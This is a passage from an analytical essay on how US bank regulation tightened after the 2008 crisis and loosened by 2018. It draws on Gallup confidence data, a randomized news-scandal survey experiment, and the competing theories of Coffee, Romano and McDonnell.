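Five provisions took effect, so stringency rose from 0 to a peak of 5, and it stood at 3 in mid-2018. The persistence formula gives 3 ÷ 5, or 0.6. If the bonus limits count as part of what Congress promised, the share is 3 ÷ 6, or 0.5. The 0.6 figure assumes that weakened provisions kept half their original strength. If they kept a quarter, persistence falls to 0.4, and if they kept three-quarters, it rises to 0.8.

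By 2018 confidence had regained only 9 of the 20 points it lost, so the figure would probably be below 0.6 after a full recovery. Still, more of the tightening survived in the United States ten years after the crisis than in the typical country that Saka and colleagues studied, where the tightening was gone within a decade. The later cuts would not change the score, because the provisions they weakened already stood at 0.5 and the scale is too coarse to show gradual weakening.

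If one counts only acts of Congress, bank rules tightened much faster than they loosened. Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act 22 months after Lehman failed, and took another 94 months to pass a law loosening bank rules. The Volcker rule followed the opposite pattern, since it took 60 months to come into force and regulators proposed loosening it 34 months later.

Confidence fell 18 points between 2007 and 2010, and the rules tightened by 5 points on the scale above, or 0.28 for each point of lost confidence. Confidence then rose 7 points by 2018 and the rules loosened by 2 points, or 0.29 for each point regained. The two ratios are almost equal, but they are poor evidence that optimism and pessimism affect regulation equally. Counting weakened provisions at a quarter or three-quarters would change the second ratio to 0.14 or 0.43, and one cycle can't show that rising confidence caused any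 of the loosening.

### Had the anger faded?

Confidence in banks had only partly recovered when Congress acted in 2018. At 30%, it was lower than in any of Gallup's surveys from 1998 to 2008. It was also two points lower than the year before, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Gallup Poll* (2018).

*In U.S., Confidence in Banks Remains Low* (Riffkin, 2014) reported that 28% of Americans had very little confidence in banks and 2% had none. In June 2026 the figures were 26% and 1%. Congress and the regulators did most of their loosening of bank rules between those two surveys, while distrust hardly changed.

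Investors were much more optimistic than the public. Dagher notes that the stock market was breaking records in early 2017, when the new administration promised to roll back Dodd-Frank. If optimism helped loosen the rules, it came more from investors and politicians than from the public.

Low salience is a better explanation than forgiveness. Salience also helps explain when the rules tightened. Confidence was about as low in June 2009 as in July 2010, but Congress didn't pass Dodd-Frank until 2010. In April 2010 a Senate committee questioned executives of the investment bank Goldman Sachs about how it made money during the crisis. Culpepper and Lee argue in *The Art of the Shitty Deal* that the hearings gave the news media a clear story and made Goldman the face of finance. Republican senators dropped their filibuster after the coverage.

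No similar story protected the rules in 2018. As Coffee observes, the public has no emotional response to the size at which a bank should face stricter supervision. People also tend to like easy credit, and banks could argue that lighter rules would mean more lending.

However, the evidence for low salience is indirect. Gallup's question measures trust, and people can distrust banks for years without thinking about capital requirements.

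### An experiment with news of bank scandals

If salience matters this much, news coverage should be able to change what people want from regulators. Culpepper, Jung and Lee, in *Banklash*, tested this in Australia, Britain, France, Germany, Switzerland and the United States. They surveyed 27,673 people in early 2020 and then invited them back for an experiment, in which 17,474 took part.

Each participant read one article, assigned at random from eight. Five described a real scandal at a large bank in the participant's own country, which for Americans was Wells Fargo. One gave only the facts, two added the reaction of a left-wing or right-wing party, one dealt with banks' hold over their regulators, and one followed a single victim. The other three were a control article with ordinary business news about a non-bank company such as Office Depot, an article praising a bank's chief executive,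 and a neutral report on banks' earnings.

Participants then responded to six statements, including one that executives who take excessive risks should face jail. The researchers combined the answers into a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 means the strictest regulation.

All five scandal articles raised support for regulation by 0.10 to 0.13 points compared with the control. That is 13% to 17% of a standard deviation, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 55th to 57th. The favorable article had no statistically reliable effect.

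This is the most direct evidence of asymmetry in the financial literature covered here, because the researchers randomly assigned people to read good or bad news. But the good news, praise for a chief executive, was a weaker stimulus than the bad news, an account of a bank cheating its customers. A fairer test would need equally strong good news. Readers were also hard to win over, because in every country but Switzerland the most common answer to a question about trust in big banks was the lowest option.

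The effect was less consistent when the researchers repeated the test between August and October 2020 with new scandals, using the article about banks' hold over regulators. The average effect was 0.06. It appeared in Australia, France and Britain but not in Germany, Switzerland or the United States. The researchers attribute the American result to the heated election campaign. They measured opinions just after people had read a single article, whereas real scandals can fill the news for months. The results also do not show how long the effect lasts.

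Anger seems to drive the effect, according to the project's summary on CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects. That would help explain how support for strict rules could weaken when people stop reading about scandals, even if they don't come to like banks more.

The survey also suggests that people who distrust banks do not necessarily want strict rules. Although trust was low, the most common American score on the regulation scale was in the middle. The questionnaire's design may partly explain this. Three of the six statements favored more regulation and three favored less, so people who agreed with everything would score in the middle. The researchers later found that the negative statements were harder to understand and kept only one.

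### Coffee, Romano and McDonnell

Legal scholars agree that Congress usually tightens financial rules after a crisis, but disagree about whether the tightening or the later loosening does more harm.

In *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank*, Coffee (2012) argues that reform is possible only after a crisis and then wears away. Banks are few, rich and well organized, while each member of the public has too little at stake to pay for lobbying. A crisis lets ambitious politicians mobilize the public for a while, but the industry later regains control. Coffee called this pattern the "Regulatory Sine Curve" and predicted that regulators would hesitate to write the rules, then enforce them weakly, and that Congress would eventually erode them.

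All three followed, which is impressive for a forecast made six years before the 2018 law. But his general claim that little of a reform often remains is too strong for Dodd-Frank, and he accepts that the surviving rules are better than those before the crisis. He also expects erosion to begin once public indignation subsides, but Congress passed the JOBS Act in the year when confidence in banks was at its lowest. His theory fits better if people stop paying attention long before they stop being angry.

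Coffee saw no similar return to deregulation in Europe by 2018. He suggests that lobbyists there have no single party or leader to win over, so reforms are both adopted and reversed more slowly. If so, the design of political institutions affects how long reforms last as much as public mood does.

Romano, a law professor at Yale, worries about tighter regulation in response to crises. In *Further Assessment of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation* she describes a pattern in which Congress legislates during a crisis, before anyone understands the causes, and adopts ready-made proposals that turn out to be flawed. The American system of checks and balances then makes the resulting laws hard to repeal. Romano (2024) reports that American financial crises are associated with new legislation, and that crisis laws differ significantly from other laws in their regulatory impact.

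Coffee's own account supports part of her criticism. He concedes that the $50 billion threshold was probably too low and that the trading banned by the Volcker rule did not cause the crash. He does regard bonuses as a cause, but Congress's response to them was the one part that never took effect.

Her claim that crisis laws are hard to undo fits this period less well. Glass-Steagall lasted 66 years, but Congress narrowed Dodd-Frank in under eight, and agencies began narrowing it sooner. She and Coffee may be measuring different things. The section on bonuses is still law but has no working rule, so a scholar who counts statutes would record no change, while one who counts working rules would record a complete failure. The bank failures of 2023 also did not produce the crisis legislation we would expect from her pattern.

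Romano's remedy is a sunset clause, which makes a law expire unless Congress renews it. The Regulatory Review describes a version with a review after five to six years. Under a five-year limit, Dodd-Frank would have expired on the day the Volcker rule took effect, before anyone could see how the rule worked. Renewal would have depended on a Republican Congress that wanted to weaken the act. A sunset clause would have let Congress correct the threshold earlier, but it would also have given the industry a fixed date to focus its lobbying on, when few voters were paying attention.

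In *Dampening Financial Regulatory Cycles* (2013), McDonnell, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, sorts theories of how financial rules change through booms and crises into three models. In the first, Congress and regulators overreact to both booms and crises, but rules are about right on average over the long run. In the second, which he associates with Romano, rules become too strict after crises and stay that way. In the third, which is close to Coffee's, rules loosen too far in booms and are too weak on average. McDonnell prefers the first model. He argues that the Federal Reserve and federal deposit insurance both grew out of crises and have proved worth keeping, while later booms allowed Congress to remove bad rules such as caps on the interest that banks could pay depositors.

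He adds that an average can hide large mistakes, and suggests two measures:

average error = sum of (actual strictness − best strictness) over all rules

squared error = sum of (actual strictness − best strictness)² over all rules

In its early years, Dodd-Frank may have been too strict in its supervision of some mid-sized banks and too loose in setting no limits on bonuses. Errors in opposite directions like these can cancel out in an average, but not when they are squared. If one rule is 10 points too strict and another is 10 points too loose, the average error is 0, but the sum of the squared errors is 100 + 100, or 200.

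McDonnell admitted that the JOBS Act was a striking counterexample to his view that rules loosen in booms, because it came so soon after the crisis. He also thought it was too early to judge Dodd-Frank. The threshold for stricter supervision has since changed much as his first model predicts. Congress first set it too low, according to Coffee, and then raised it above the size of all three large banks that failed in 2023. It is harder to say whether the average is about right, because that depends on the best level of regulation, which the three scholars disagree about more than anything that happened after 2008.
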